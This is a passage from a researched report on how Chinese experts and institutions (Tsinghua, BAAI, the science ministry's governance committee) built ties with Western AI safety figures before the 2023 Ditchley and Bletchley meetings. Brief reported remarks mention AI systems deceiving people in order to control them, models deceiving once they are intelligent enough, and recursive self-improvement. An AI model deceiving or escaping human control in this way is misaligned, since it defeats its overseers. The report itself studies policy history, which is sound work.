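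The norms have a weaker link to China's later ethics rules. In March 2022 the Party and the State Council issued general opinions on the ethics of science. CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* summarises them as giving universities, laboratories and other research institutions the main responsibility for ethics reviews, giving MOST overall oversight, and naming AI as one of the fields that most needed scrutiny. MOST had published a draft of the opinions in July 2021, two months before the norms came out. In September 2023, MOST and nine other bodies issued detailed measures on ethics review. The measures cite a law on scientific progress and the 2022 opinions as their basis, but don't mention the norms.

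In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued separate measures for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes a full translation. Reviewers must assess each project on six points, five of which match the basic requirements of 2021: human well-being, fairness, privacy, accountability, and whether the system is controllable and trustworthy. Transparency has replaced ethical education as the sixth. The new measures do not name the norms among their sources either, and these points are common in AI ethics worldwide, so any influence is also inferred. Reviewers can reject a project or suspend one they have already approved, powers the committee never had.

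### Xue Lan between ministry, university and foreign partners

Xue's ties to the United States are much older than the debate about catastrophic AI risk. According to his Tsinghua biography, he received a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991 and then taught at George Washington University. He returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua, where he served as associate dean and then dean of the school of public policy from 2000 to 2018. His research covers science policy, crisis management and global governance. He now runs I-AIIG and Schwarzman College, a Tsinghua graduate college with many foreign students.

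Alongside his academic posts, he chairs the Governance Expert Committee, sits on the older advisory committee, and is a counsellor of the State Council, an advisory position. Abroad, he is an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident fellow of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He has also served on a UN committee of experts on public administration and on the leadership panel of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. I-AIIG's *XUE Lan* also lists an advisory group at the OECD.

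Hardly any of these foreign positions involved AI, let alone human extinction, but they made Xue easy to invite. A Western organiser who wanted someone with official standing in Beijing and long experience of American universities had few other choices. In October 2023, Xue and Gao co-signed a paper on extreme AI risks with Western scientists. Zeng was by then advising UN bodies.

Xue's roles overlapped in Washington on 30 April 2026, when he and Zeng joined Max Tegmark on a panel about existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened on Capitol Hill. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) has a transcript of Xue's answers. When Sanders asked what China was doing about the risks, Xue said it was trying to balance innovation and safety, and began with agile governance, the eighth of the 2019 principles. He said regulators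 should act quickly even if their rules have gaps, fix the gaps later, and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge is enough, except when there is a clear danger to the public.

Xue then described how China had built its rules in stages, from governance principles to data protection laws and regulations such as those for generative AI. He admitted that China's system had "weaknesses and problems" but did not specify any. He was more critical of international efforts, which he called fragmented and less effective than they should be. Xue had helped write the policy he was describing to his foreign partners, so his account was well informed but hardly detached.

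### Limits, and the reorganisation of 2023

The committee could only advise, and the ministry it advised had little part in the first binding AI rules. Little is known about the committee's meetings beyond the first one and the public launches of its two documents. It is therefore impossible to tell which members argued for the clauses on advanced AI and human control, whether anyone objected, or how much ministry officials changed the drafts.

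In March 2023 the national legislature approved a reorganisation of the Party and the government. The plan, which CSET translated as *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), created a Central Science and Technology Commission to put the Party in charge of science policy. MOST became the commission's executive office but lost many of its own functions. For example, according to a People's Daily summary, planning for high-tech industries went to the industry ministry, which led the AI ethics measures of 2026. MOST kept responsibility for international scientific cooperation, which fits with its leading the delegation to Bletchley Park eight months later.

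The plan also moved the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, a separate and broader body, from the State Council to the new Party commission. It does not list the Governance Expert Committee among the science bodies to be kept, moved or closed, perhaps because the committee was too minor to mention.

The committee may still exist, at least formally. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list of Zeng's posts on his research project's website, gives his membership as "2019-" with no end date and includes a post he took up in 2024. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, a biography from a British research programme, also lists the committee. Xue's Tsinghua biography still calls him the committee's chair, but academics often leave old posts on such pages. The byline of his October 2026 essay on global AI governance gave only his university positions. Whether or not the committee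 still meets, the ethics rules that Chinese AI developers must now follow come from the ministries.

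## Tsinghua University's AI institutes

Many of the Chinese experts who discussed extreme AI risk with foreigners in 2023 worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's committee, was a professor there. The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the Ditchley Park meeting, each ran a Tsinghua institute. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, ran the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which had been talking to American experts about military AI for several years.

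The university's history explains part of this. Tsinghua opened in 1911 as a school that prepared students for study in the United States, and Singer and colleagues point to its extensive academic partnerships abroad. It is also a leading science and engineering university with close links to government. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities tend to follow national ones. A foreign organiser who invited a Tsinghua professor could therefore expect the professor to be used to working with foreigners, and Beijing would probably raise few objections.

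Tsinghua also created several bodies that foreigners could approach. Tsinghua University (2021) listed four institutes devoted to AI or its social effects, not counting Yao's computer science institute or CISS. Several professors held posts in more than one of them, so a visitor who knew one of these professors could easily meet people from the other bodies.

### The policy institute

Tsinghua approved the creation of I-AIIG in April 2020, about a year after the Governance Expert Committee began work. I-AIIG's *Overview* lists its aims as studying AI governance, increasing the university's influence, and providing "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in the field. Its official purposes thus included helping China take part in international talks.

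Xue heads I-AIIG, Yao chairs its academic committee, and Fu is its honorary dean. I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* also lists Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang Bo, Gao Wen and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, another of the Ditchley Park conveners. Russell's membership formally ties him to the Chinese conveners, but it is unclear when he joined, so it could be a result of the 2023 meeting. Two other US-based scholars, the computer scientist Yolanda Gil and the ethicist Wendell Wallach, were members by December 2021.

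I-AIIG's *Administration* lists four administrative staff. The institute also has researchers, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students. One of its vice deans, Xiao Qian, is also a deputy director of CISS. I-AIIG's Chinese website sorts its projects into government, company and self-directed research. This suggests that ministries and businesses both pay for some of the work, though the share from each is unclear.

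*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) looks for Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. It recommends I-AIIG as a partner for international cooperation but not for testing AI models, because the institute does policy rather than technical research. I-AIIG's partners abroad include Cambridge University, the Technical University of Munich, Carnegie Mellon University and two United Nations bodies.

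I-AIIG's early output had little to do with catastrophic risk. The institute held lectures and published newsletters on AI governance, and its *Publications* include an April 2021 report on AI in China's response to COVID-19. I-AIIG's *Research Focus* now lists "Extreme AI risks and safety governance" first among its research areas, and also mentions systems that people might be unable to control.

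### Four forums, 2020 to 2023

I-AIIG's main event is the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which took place every December from 2020 to 2023. In 2023, Concordia AI called it "arguably the most significant governance-focused AI conference in China". The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) supported the forum from the start.

| Forum | Format | Foreign and international partners | Place of frontier risk |
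|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 December 2020 | Hosted by Tsinghua, with an online audience | UNDP | No session devoted to it |
| 4–5 December 2021 | Beijing and online | UNDP, Technical University of Munich, a Cambridge research centre, Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Not among the announced topics |
| 9–10 December 2022 | Online | UNDP and three other UN agencies, Technical University of Munich, Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Not among the stated concerns |
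| 8–9 December 2023 | Hong Kong, with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) | UN agencies, including UNDP | A keynote speech and a three-hour session |

The first forum brought together 70 guests, according to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020*. Officials from MOST, the foreign ministry and the industry ministry spoke on the opening morning, followed by Yao and Zhang Bo. I-AIIG's *Agenda* lists thematic sessions on the pandemic, sustainable development, international security, international cooperation, and data and AI security.

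Two of the foreign speakers were known for their concern about superintelligence. Max Tegmark told the session on sustainable development that countries were "going to all win together, or all lose together", according to UNDP. Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who argues that people may be unable to control superintelligent AI, spoke about the future of AI in a session that BAAI organised. So the Tsinghua professors had some opportunity to hear these arguments in 2020, though the organisers had not made them a theme.

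The 2021 forum was larger, with more than 500 participants. Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021) covered topics including biased algorithms, climate change, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the metaverse, an imagined successor to the internet that people would enter through virtual reality. I-AIIG's *About the Forum* for that year also covered privacy and inequality. Li Meng, a vice minister at MOST, and Xu Xiaolan, a vice minister at the industry ministry, gave speeches.

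The 2022 forum opened nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The background note in I-AIIG's *About the Forum* for 2022 mentions the rapid growth of very large pre-trained models, but the problems it names are security, privacy and equity. Beate Trankmann, UNDP's representative in China, addressed both vice ministers by name, then warned of recruitment software that favoured men and credit scores that disadvantaged women (Trankmann, 2022, *Opening Remarks by Ms Beate Trankmann*).

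Frontier risk became part of the main programme in December 2023. According to HKUST's *Schedule* (2023), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another convener of the Ditchley Park meeting, gave a video keynote on managing frontier AI risks. That afternoon Concordia AI chaired a session on frontier AI safety with speakers from Cambridge University, Singapore's government and the American AI companies Anthropic and xAI.

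Concordia AI also published a summary of the session. Zhou Bowen of the Governance Expert Committee, by then a Tsinghua professor, said AI governance should cover existential risks, among other dangers. He expected that aligning models with human values would eventually take more computing power than training them. Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS, wanted politicians to talk less about competition and export controls and more about common interests. At the end, Concordia AI released a draft report, co-written by I-AIIG, on best practices for frontier AI developers. Attention to frontier risk was still limited, since UNDP's session on sustainable development ran at the same time and many other talks were about fairness, law or industry.

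This change came a year after ChatGPT's release and five weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, so the forum cannot have done much to prepare Chinese experts for that autumn's arguments. But it gave them three years of regular contact with foreign specialists and UN officials. MOST was also willing to send a vice minister to this international meeting on AI governance well before it sent Wu Zhaohui to Britain.

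### Fu Ying and the security centre

Fu made her foreign contacts as a diplomat. She served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain before becoming a vice foreign minister, and Singer and colleagues describe her as one of the highest-ranking women in the ministry's history. She then chaired the national legislature's foreign affairs committee. Western diplomats and think tank heads already knew her when she took charge of CISS, which Tsinghua founded in 2018.

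CISS also works on subjects other than AI. It organises the World Peace Forum, an annual conference in Beijing where former politicians and strategists discuss security. Its best-known work on AI is a track two dialogue with the Brookings Institution on AI and national security. Elmgren and Guest found that many CISS staff also worked for I-AIIG, which made it easier for the university to combine discussions of military AI and AI governance.

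CISS used I-AIIG's forum to continue its security work in public. Its 2020 session opened with speeches by Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. The panel that followed included a senior engineer from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that supplies the Chinese military. The next year, as CISS (2021) reported, the centre ran a session with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. Eleven experts took part, from countries including the United States, Russia, India and Japan.

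On 16 June 2020, CISS and I-AIIG held an online panel on AI after the pandemic. The speakers were Russell, Tegmark, Wallach, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang, several of whom met again at Ditchley Park. CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* (2020) summarises what each of them said.

Russell proposed that people should always know whether they are talking to a machine, that no machine should be allowed to decide to kill a human, and that countries should avoid an arms race over strong AI. Tegmark spoke about US-China relations and the need for global cooperation. Xue called AI "simply a tool whose role depends on our choice", and Ya-Qin Zhang discussed how companies should obtain users' consent before using their data.

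Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang had spoken on the same video panel more than three years before they convened the Ditchley Park meeting. One panel is only a slight connection, however, and in CISS's summaries of their speeches, the Chinese speakers did not take up Russell's point about strong AI.

### Andrew Yao and the computer scientists

Yao had the strongest scientific reputation of the group. Born in Shanghai and raised in Taiwan, he earned doctorates at Harvard and the University of Illinois and taught at several leading American universities. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the theory of computation. He left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and is the only Turing Award winner in China. Western computer scientists knew him as a colleague long before the first dialogues on AI safety.

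Yao leads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which includes the Yao Class, an elite undergraduate programme. Graduates of the class have founded several Chinese AI companies, so Yao had former students throughout the industry. One of these founders, Yin Qi of Megvii, sat on the Governance Expert Committee. Yao also had standing with China's leaders, and Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024.

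The institute also gave Yao a way to bring foreign scientists to Beijing. Tsinghua IIIS once announced a talk by Russell on designing AI systems that are "provably safe and beneficial", however capable they become. The announcement is undated, so it does not show whether Yao knew Russell's ideas before ChatGPT. Yao's pioneering research on how several parties can compute something together without revealing their data to one another would have led him to other concerns about AI.

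### Ya-Qin Zhang and the industry institute

Ya-Qin Zhang earned his doctorate at George Washington University, then worked for Microsoft, where he ran its research laboratory in Beijing, and was president of the Chinese search company Baidu until 2019. He knew executives and engineers in both China and the United States, whereas Yao's contacts were mostly academic.

Tsinghua launched the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) in December 2020 with Ya-Qin Zhang as dean. China Daily's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020) describes its purpose as using AI to modernise industry, making breakthroughs in the core technology and training specialists together with companies. That purpose did not include addressing catastrophic risk. Because AIR promotes AI and gains little from talk of human extinction, its dean's warnings are somewhat more credible than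 those of someone who sells safety products.

### Before or after ChatGPT

All three had foreign contacts well before ChatGPT. The evidence that they were worried about catastrophic risk is mostly later.

| Person | Remarks on AI before ChatGPT | Earliest clear warning with a known date |
|---|---|---|
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Privacy and users' consent, June 2020 | May 2023, when he signed the statement on the risk of extinction |
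| Andrew Yao | Privacy and data security, December 2021 | October 2023, in the Ditchley Park statement |
| Fu Ying | Principles calling for AI to be *anquan* and controllable, 2019 | October 2024 at the latest |

Each person was concerned by these dates at the latest, and any of them may have raised the subject earlier. The remarks from 2020 and 2021 survive as short summaries by the university's press staff, and the organisers had asked the speakers about the pandemic or inclusive governance, not superintelligence. Yao gave many talks in Chinese, so he had probably thought about the problem before October 2023.

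Fu's case is the least clear. Her 2019 principles used the same ambiguous vocabulary as official policy, and her work at CISS was about weapons and relations between states. An accident with military AI could kill many people without involving a system that nobody can control. In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest listed her among people who had made several statements about extreme AI risks, but they did not date the first.

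Yao's warnings have since become more direct. He said at a conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that AI could become a new species far more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, the California institute where Yudkowsky worked, quotes a later warning: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people".

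Unlike Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, who had studied strong AI for years before ChatGPT, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of the Tsinghua group seem to have formed ties with foreign colleagues before they voiced concern publicly. Those colleagues may have persuaded them, but seeing the new models could also have been enough. Bengio also first became prominent as a voice on catastrophic risk in 2023, and he did not need Chinese contacts to hear these arguments.

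### At Ditchley Park but not on Bletchley's list

From 18 to 20 October 2023, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the Ditchley Park meeting with Bengio and Russell. AIR announced its dean's role on its website in *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), which says that more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended. The university was evidently proud of the meeting, and its professors could take part openly.

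Despite its professors' close ties with Western scientists, Tsinghua is not on the list of participating organisations that the British government published for the Bletchley Park summit two weeks later. The list includes two other Chinese bodies with an interest in AI safety, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI. Because it names organisations rather than people, a Tsinghua professor could still have attended in another capacity, for example as an adviser to the Chinese government delegation.

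## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Tsinghua's professors mostly met foreign colleagues at policy events, whereas the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) ran a large research conference that attracted many Western scientists. BAAI also built AI models, and some of its guests came to discuss the risks of this technology.

### A laboratory with many backers

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at an event attended by the science minister, Wang Zhigang, and Beijing's mayor, Chen Jining. Huang Tiejun became the first dean, as Deng (2018) reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. The city had already founded similar institutes for brain science and quantum information. On the day BAAI opened, the city also issued a plan to encourage frontier AI research and joint laboratories, according to Xinhua's *Beijing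 issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018).

Beijing's science commission and the government of Haidian, a district with many universities, set up BAAI with support from MOST. ChinAI (2019), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, lists Peking University, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii as other supporters. The Chinese news site Huanqiu adds ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan. *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), an article in the Party-run newspaper Global Times, calls BAAI "private". That may be correct about its legal form, but Deng writes that the city and district governments direct it.

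At first BAAI mainly supported other people's research. It planned to choose 300 AI scholars over three years, fund them at about $71,000 a year, and open ten joint laboratories with companies. The first two were with Megvii and JD.com, which employed Governance Expert Committee members Yin Qi and Zhou Bowen, respectively. Two other members, Huang and Zeng Yi, held posts at BAAI, so four of the committee's seven members had some link to it.

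Ding doubted that BAAI was adding much to the science. For example, Huang had credited it with the world's largest dataset for training AI to detect objects, but the paper introducing that dataset came from Megvii. Ding did think BAAI's work on ethics and safety was good.

BAAI then became a serious developer. By 2021 it had more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers, according to Beijing Daily, and aimed to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions within its first decade. That year it presented a version of its WuDao model with more than a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and advertised it as the largest in the world. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later singled out BAAI as a leading developer (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

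The founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, came from industry. ChinaTalk reports that he joined Hewlett-Packard's Silicon Valley laboratory in 1995 and returned to China four years later. There he helped build up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which Ya-Qin Zhang later ran. Huang, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on strong AI, has since become BAAI's chairman. He described BAAI's role as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" in an interview summarised in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025).

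Zhang Hongjiang now works for a venture capital firm. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), he said the world spends far too little on keeping AI under control. He wanted developers to focus on testing their models rather than making them more capable.

### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, six months after it opened. Zeng led the drafting. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's English text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, contains 15 short principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance.

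Under the principles, developers should respect human privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy, and make their systems controllable, traceable and as fair as possible. Users should know enough about a system to avoid misusing it. The governance principles call for caution about applications that could greatly affect employment, and for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

The last principle, on long-term planning, encourages researchers to keep studying "the potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". AGI is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The principle also recommends "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature, but does not describe them.

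The Governance Expert Committee published its national principles 23 days later. Their clause on future risks mentions only more advanced AI, not AGI or superintelligence. Zeng and Huang belonged to both bodies. If either of them raised these concepts with the committee, the ministry document still omitted the explicit terms, perhaps because other members or officials found them too speculative.

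Peking University, Tsinghua and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the Beijing principles. So did an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). The league's endorsement is weaker evidence of those companies' views than their own signatures would have been, and the principles did not bind any of them. Still, leading Chinese institutions had publicly endorsed a text about superintelligence four years before the Ditchley Park meeting.

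### Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researchers

Zeng was also the founding director of BAAI's research centre on AI ethics. Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls it the Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development, while the Swiss foundation GESDA gives it a name that includes "Ethics and Safety". Zeng's main post was at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and he advised several UN bodies.

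Zeng's formal partnership with Cambridge was through the Institute of Automation. On 4 November 2019, he and Huw Price, a philosopher at the Leverhulme Centre, launched the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance in Beijing. The guests included a deputy director of BAAI, the British embassy's head of digital policy and the deputy director of a MOST research centre, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Officials of both governments therefore knew about the partnership four years before Britain invited China to Bletchley Park, but their attendance does not show that the partnership influenced the invitation.

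Price and a colleague had organised a workshop on trust between cultures that July, and Zeng took part. The workshop led to a paper by three Cambridge researchers, Zeng and a Peking University philosopher. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone et al., 2020) argued that misunderstandings undermine trust between East and West more than is often supposed.

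One of their examples is China's social credit system. Western commentators often described it as a single score for every citizen, but other scholars had found that it was a set of separate schemes, many aimed at problems such as fraud and local corruption. Chinese observers tended to treat the United States as representative of the whole West.

Translation added to the confusion. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues say that China's 2017 AI plan aimed for the country to become "a primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's translators wrote "the world's primary" centre, which Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, took to mean that China planned to dominate the industry. Chinese has no articles, so the original wording does not show which translation is right.

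The paper accepts that some disagreements are real, but argues that people can adopt the same rule for different reasons. For instance, Buddhist and Western philosophies differ about the individual's place in the universe, yet both can support human rights. Critics worry that this approach produces norms with hardly any content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust if several traditions support it for their own reasons.

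They propose four practical steps:

- Chinese and Western researchers should work together on questions such as which AI issues need global rules and which can differ by country.
- Universities and others should translate important papers and policy documents.
- Major AI conferences should alternate between continents, so that the same people do not always face the cost of travel and the trouble of getting a visa.
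- Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers should have joint or exchange programmes.

The paper argues that academics can influence governments, citing the arms control experts who gave Washington and Moscow a shared understanding of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh later made a similar comparison with the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking when their governments hardly trusted each other.

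The paper discusses catastrophic risk only near the end. It says that superintelligent systems might endanger civilisation, and that countries should start early on the cooperation needed to deal with them, which may take decades to build.

The paper's claim that misunderstanding is a major cause of mistrust is plausible but weakly supported. It relies on selected examples and on a workshop of scholars already involved in international projects, and the paper leaves conflicts of power between states largely to later research. Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh did follow some of their own advice. They started a translation series in 2021, and CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) records that they chaired their third annual workshop in December 2022.

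### The June 2023 conference

BAAI's annual conference reached many more people than these workshops. About 1,500 people attended the first one in 2019, including experts from the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. By 2023 the conference was among the most prominent places in China for Chinese and Western researchers to meet, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*.

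The 2023 conference took place on 9 and 10 June. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who led China's delegation to Bletchley Park five months later, spoke at the opening ceremony, as did a deputy mayor of Beijing. *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*, the Washington think tank CSIS's introduction to a Chinese newspaper report, says he expected ChatGPT to bring a "new industrial revolution" with large effects on labour, production and business. He called brain-computer intelligence and human-machine cooperation important directions for AI.

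The reported highlights of Wu's speech concerned economic and technical progress, not catastrophic risk. His presence was also fairly routine, since another vice minister of science, Li Meng, had spoken at the 2019 conference. But it shows that Wu already knew BAAI and its conference before he went to Bletchley Park.

The following day, Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated the full-day safety and alignment forum, which had speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua and Peking University. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

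Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the event by video. He predicted that AI might surpass human experts in nearly every field within ten years, and cited the UN's nuclear agency as an example of countries managing a dangerous technology together. He said that aligning such systems would need "the best minds from around the world", and that he hoped Chinese researchers would contribute.

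According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), Altman also proposed that countries agree on standards through a process open to all of them and find ways to verify that others were developing powerful AI safely. He wanted researchers to share more of their safety results while respecting intellectual property. He did not ask Chinese or American companies to slow down, so OpenAI could make these requests without giving up its lead.

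Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao discussed how to make AI decisions reflect everyone's interests, and how countries could cooperate before an arms race over AGI began. Huang talked about how difficult it is to control something more intelligent than people. He said the discussion could not be closed because so little was known about building safe AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google, gave the closing speech. He thought superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to expect, and feared that it would become very good at deceiving people and use this to control them. He knew of no examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things" when the gap in intelligence was large. His one small comfort was that AI had not evolved as humans had, and so might not share their competitive and aggressive goals. He hoped that younger researchers would find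 a solution.

Max Tegmark, who had spoken the day before, argued that scientists could understand artificial neural networks more easily than brains because they can examine and alter every artificial neuron. He said this could eventually lead to systems that are guaranteed to be trustworthy. Global Times gave more space to his praise for China, which he called "uniquely positioned" to shape AI research and regulation.

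Other speakers were less worried. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said existing systems were far from human-level intelligence. He expected future systems to be controllable, because their designers would set their goals and could build them without a drive to dominate the world.

At the same conference, BAAI released WuDao 3.0, a family of models that anyone could download. Its language models had 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, far fewer than BAAI's 2021 model. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) casts doubt on BAAI's claim that the models met Chinese data requirements, because BAAI had trained them partly on internet sources such as Wikipedia and code repositories. BAAI also introduced FlagEval, a set of more than 84,000 questions for measuring models' accuracy, efficiency and robustness, none of which deals directly with the dangers that Hinton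 and Huang described.

Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, three of the four scientists who convened the Ditchley Park meeting that October, spoke at the conference. Russell had appeared on a video panel with Ya-Qin Zhang in 2020, but his discussion with Yao is a closer precedent because it covered the subject of the Ditchley Park statement. It also shows that Yao took the problem seriously at least four months before he signed that statement. It is less certain whether the plan for Ditchley Park grew out of the Beijing conference, since Russell and Yao had other ways to meet.

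### American restrictions and the 2026 conference

In February 2025, BAAI co-founded the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to Tsinghua University. A month later, the US Department of Commerce added BAAI to its Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. The department listed BAAI with several Chinese computing companies and accused the group of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and chips for customers with close ties to China's military. BAAI objected to the decision.

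Exporters now need a licence to send BAAI any goods, software or technology that American export law covers. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so for BAAI the listing mainly extended the controls to more ordinary equipment and unpublished technical information. Americans can still speak at BAAI's conferences and discuss published research with its scientists, though some universities and companies may prefer to avoid a listed organisation. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues proposed better translations and more exchanges as remedies, but these would do little to settle a dispute about military use.

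Zeng has meanwhile built up his safety work elsewhere. Responsible AI UK lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and *AI Safety Risks Come to the Fore* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) describes him as a professor at Renmin University in Beijing.

Foreigners still took part in BAAI's conference after the Entity List decision. Two American winners of the Turing Award, Whitfield Diffie and Andrew Barto, addressed the opening ceremony in June 2026, according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026). Diffie spoke about AI and information security, and thought AI could help test cryptographic systems. CGTN (2026) names AI safety as one of the conference's topics. The conference also included discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models keep improving their own code, according to a journalist's account on a University of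 Georgia website, *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*.

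## Chinese experts in international AI ethics bodies

While BAAI was bringing foreign scientists to Beijing, a few Chinese experts were helping international organisations write AI principles and standards. China took part in organisations that admit nearly every country, and in the G20, a group of large economies. It did not belong to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, or to the Global Partnership on AI, which began as a project of the G7 countries.

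| Body | Work on AI before 2023 | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | Member; Zeng Yi sat on the drafting group |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Guidance on AI in health, 2021 | Member; Zeng sat on the expert group |
| Joint ISO and IEC committee on AI | Technical standards, from 2017 | Member through its national standards body |
| G20 | AI principles, 2019 | Member |
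| OECD | AI principles, 2019 | Not a member |
| Global Partnership on AI | Expert working groups, from 2020 | Not a member |

In June 2019, China accepted AI principles whose wording came largely from the OECD, where it had no vote. G20 ministers endorsed these principles a few weeks after OECD governments adopted theirs, and about a week before the Governance Expert Committee published its own. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the G20 principles were drawn from the OECD's. They cover fairness, transparency, security and accountability, but not systems that people can no longer control.

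By being outside the Global Partnership, Chinese experts probably missed out mainly on routine personal contact. The Partnership's founders included the United States, Britain, France and the European Union, and its working groups brought together people who advised those governments. Some Chinese academics had other opportunities for this kind of contact, such as Xue Lan's place on an OECD advisory group.

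The joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. National standards bodies send the delegates, many of them engineers from companies and industry institutes, and the committee works on topics such as terminology, data quality and risk management. The WHO group's work was closer to ethics, but its guidance covered patients' autonomy and privacy, and software that works badly for people unlike those in its training data. Chinese members had little reason to discuss human extinction in either body.

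### Drafting the UNESCO recommendation

In November 2019 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, decided to write a global standard on AI ethics. Its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 independent experts, balanced by region, in March 2020. Zeng was one of them, according to *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), a page from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs. The experts worked online because of the pandemic and had a first draft after about six weeks.

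UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) calls, in its passage on safety and security, for continuous support for research on the risks of different approaches to "long-term AI", in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". The draft does not define long-term AI or identify who wrote this sentence.

Zeng is the most likely author. He had helped write the Beijing AI Principles a year earlier, which contain a similar clause, and he later founded a Center for Long-term AI. The draft's preamble also cites the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, another of his projects, so he evidently got some of his own work into the text.

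The sentence no longer appears in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which the same experts completed that September. Between June and August, UNESCO had collected more than 50,000 comments through an online survey, regional meetings and public workshops. The draft's passage on safety mentions neither long-term AI nor catastrophic harms, and says instead that better access to good data, with protection for privacy, will make AI safe. UNESCO did not publish a reason for the change.

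The May draft also included a value called "Living in harmony". When Britain asked about the source of its passage on human interconnection, the answer was Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that one scholar sums up as "a human being is a human being because of other human beings". The heading could suggest Chinese influence, because harmony is a favourite word of Chinese officials and opens the Governance Expert Committee's 2019 principles. Zeng may have liked the heading, but he was probably not the source of the idea. The final text calls the value "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

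### What China's government argued

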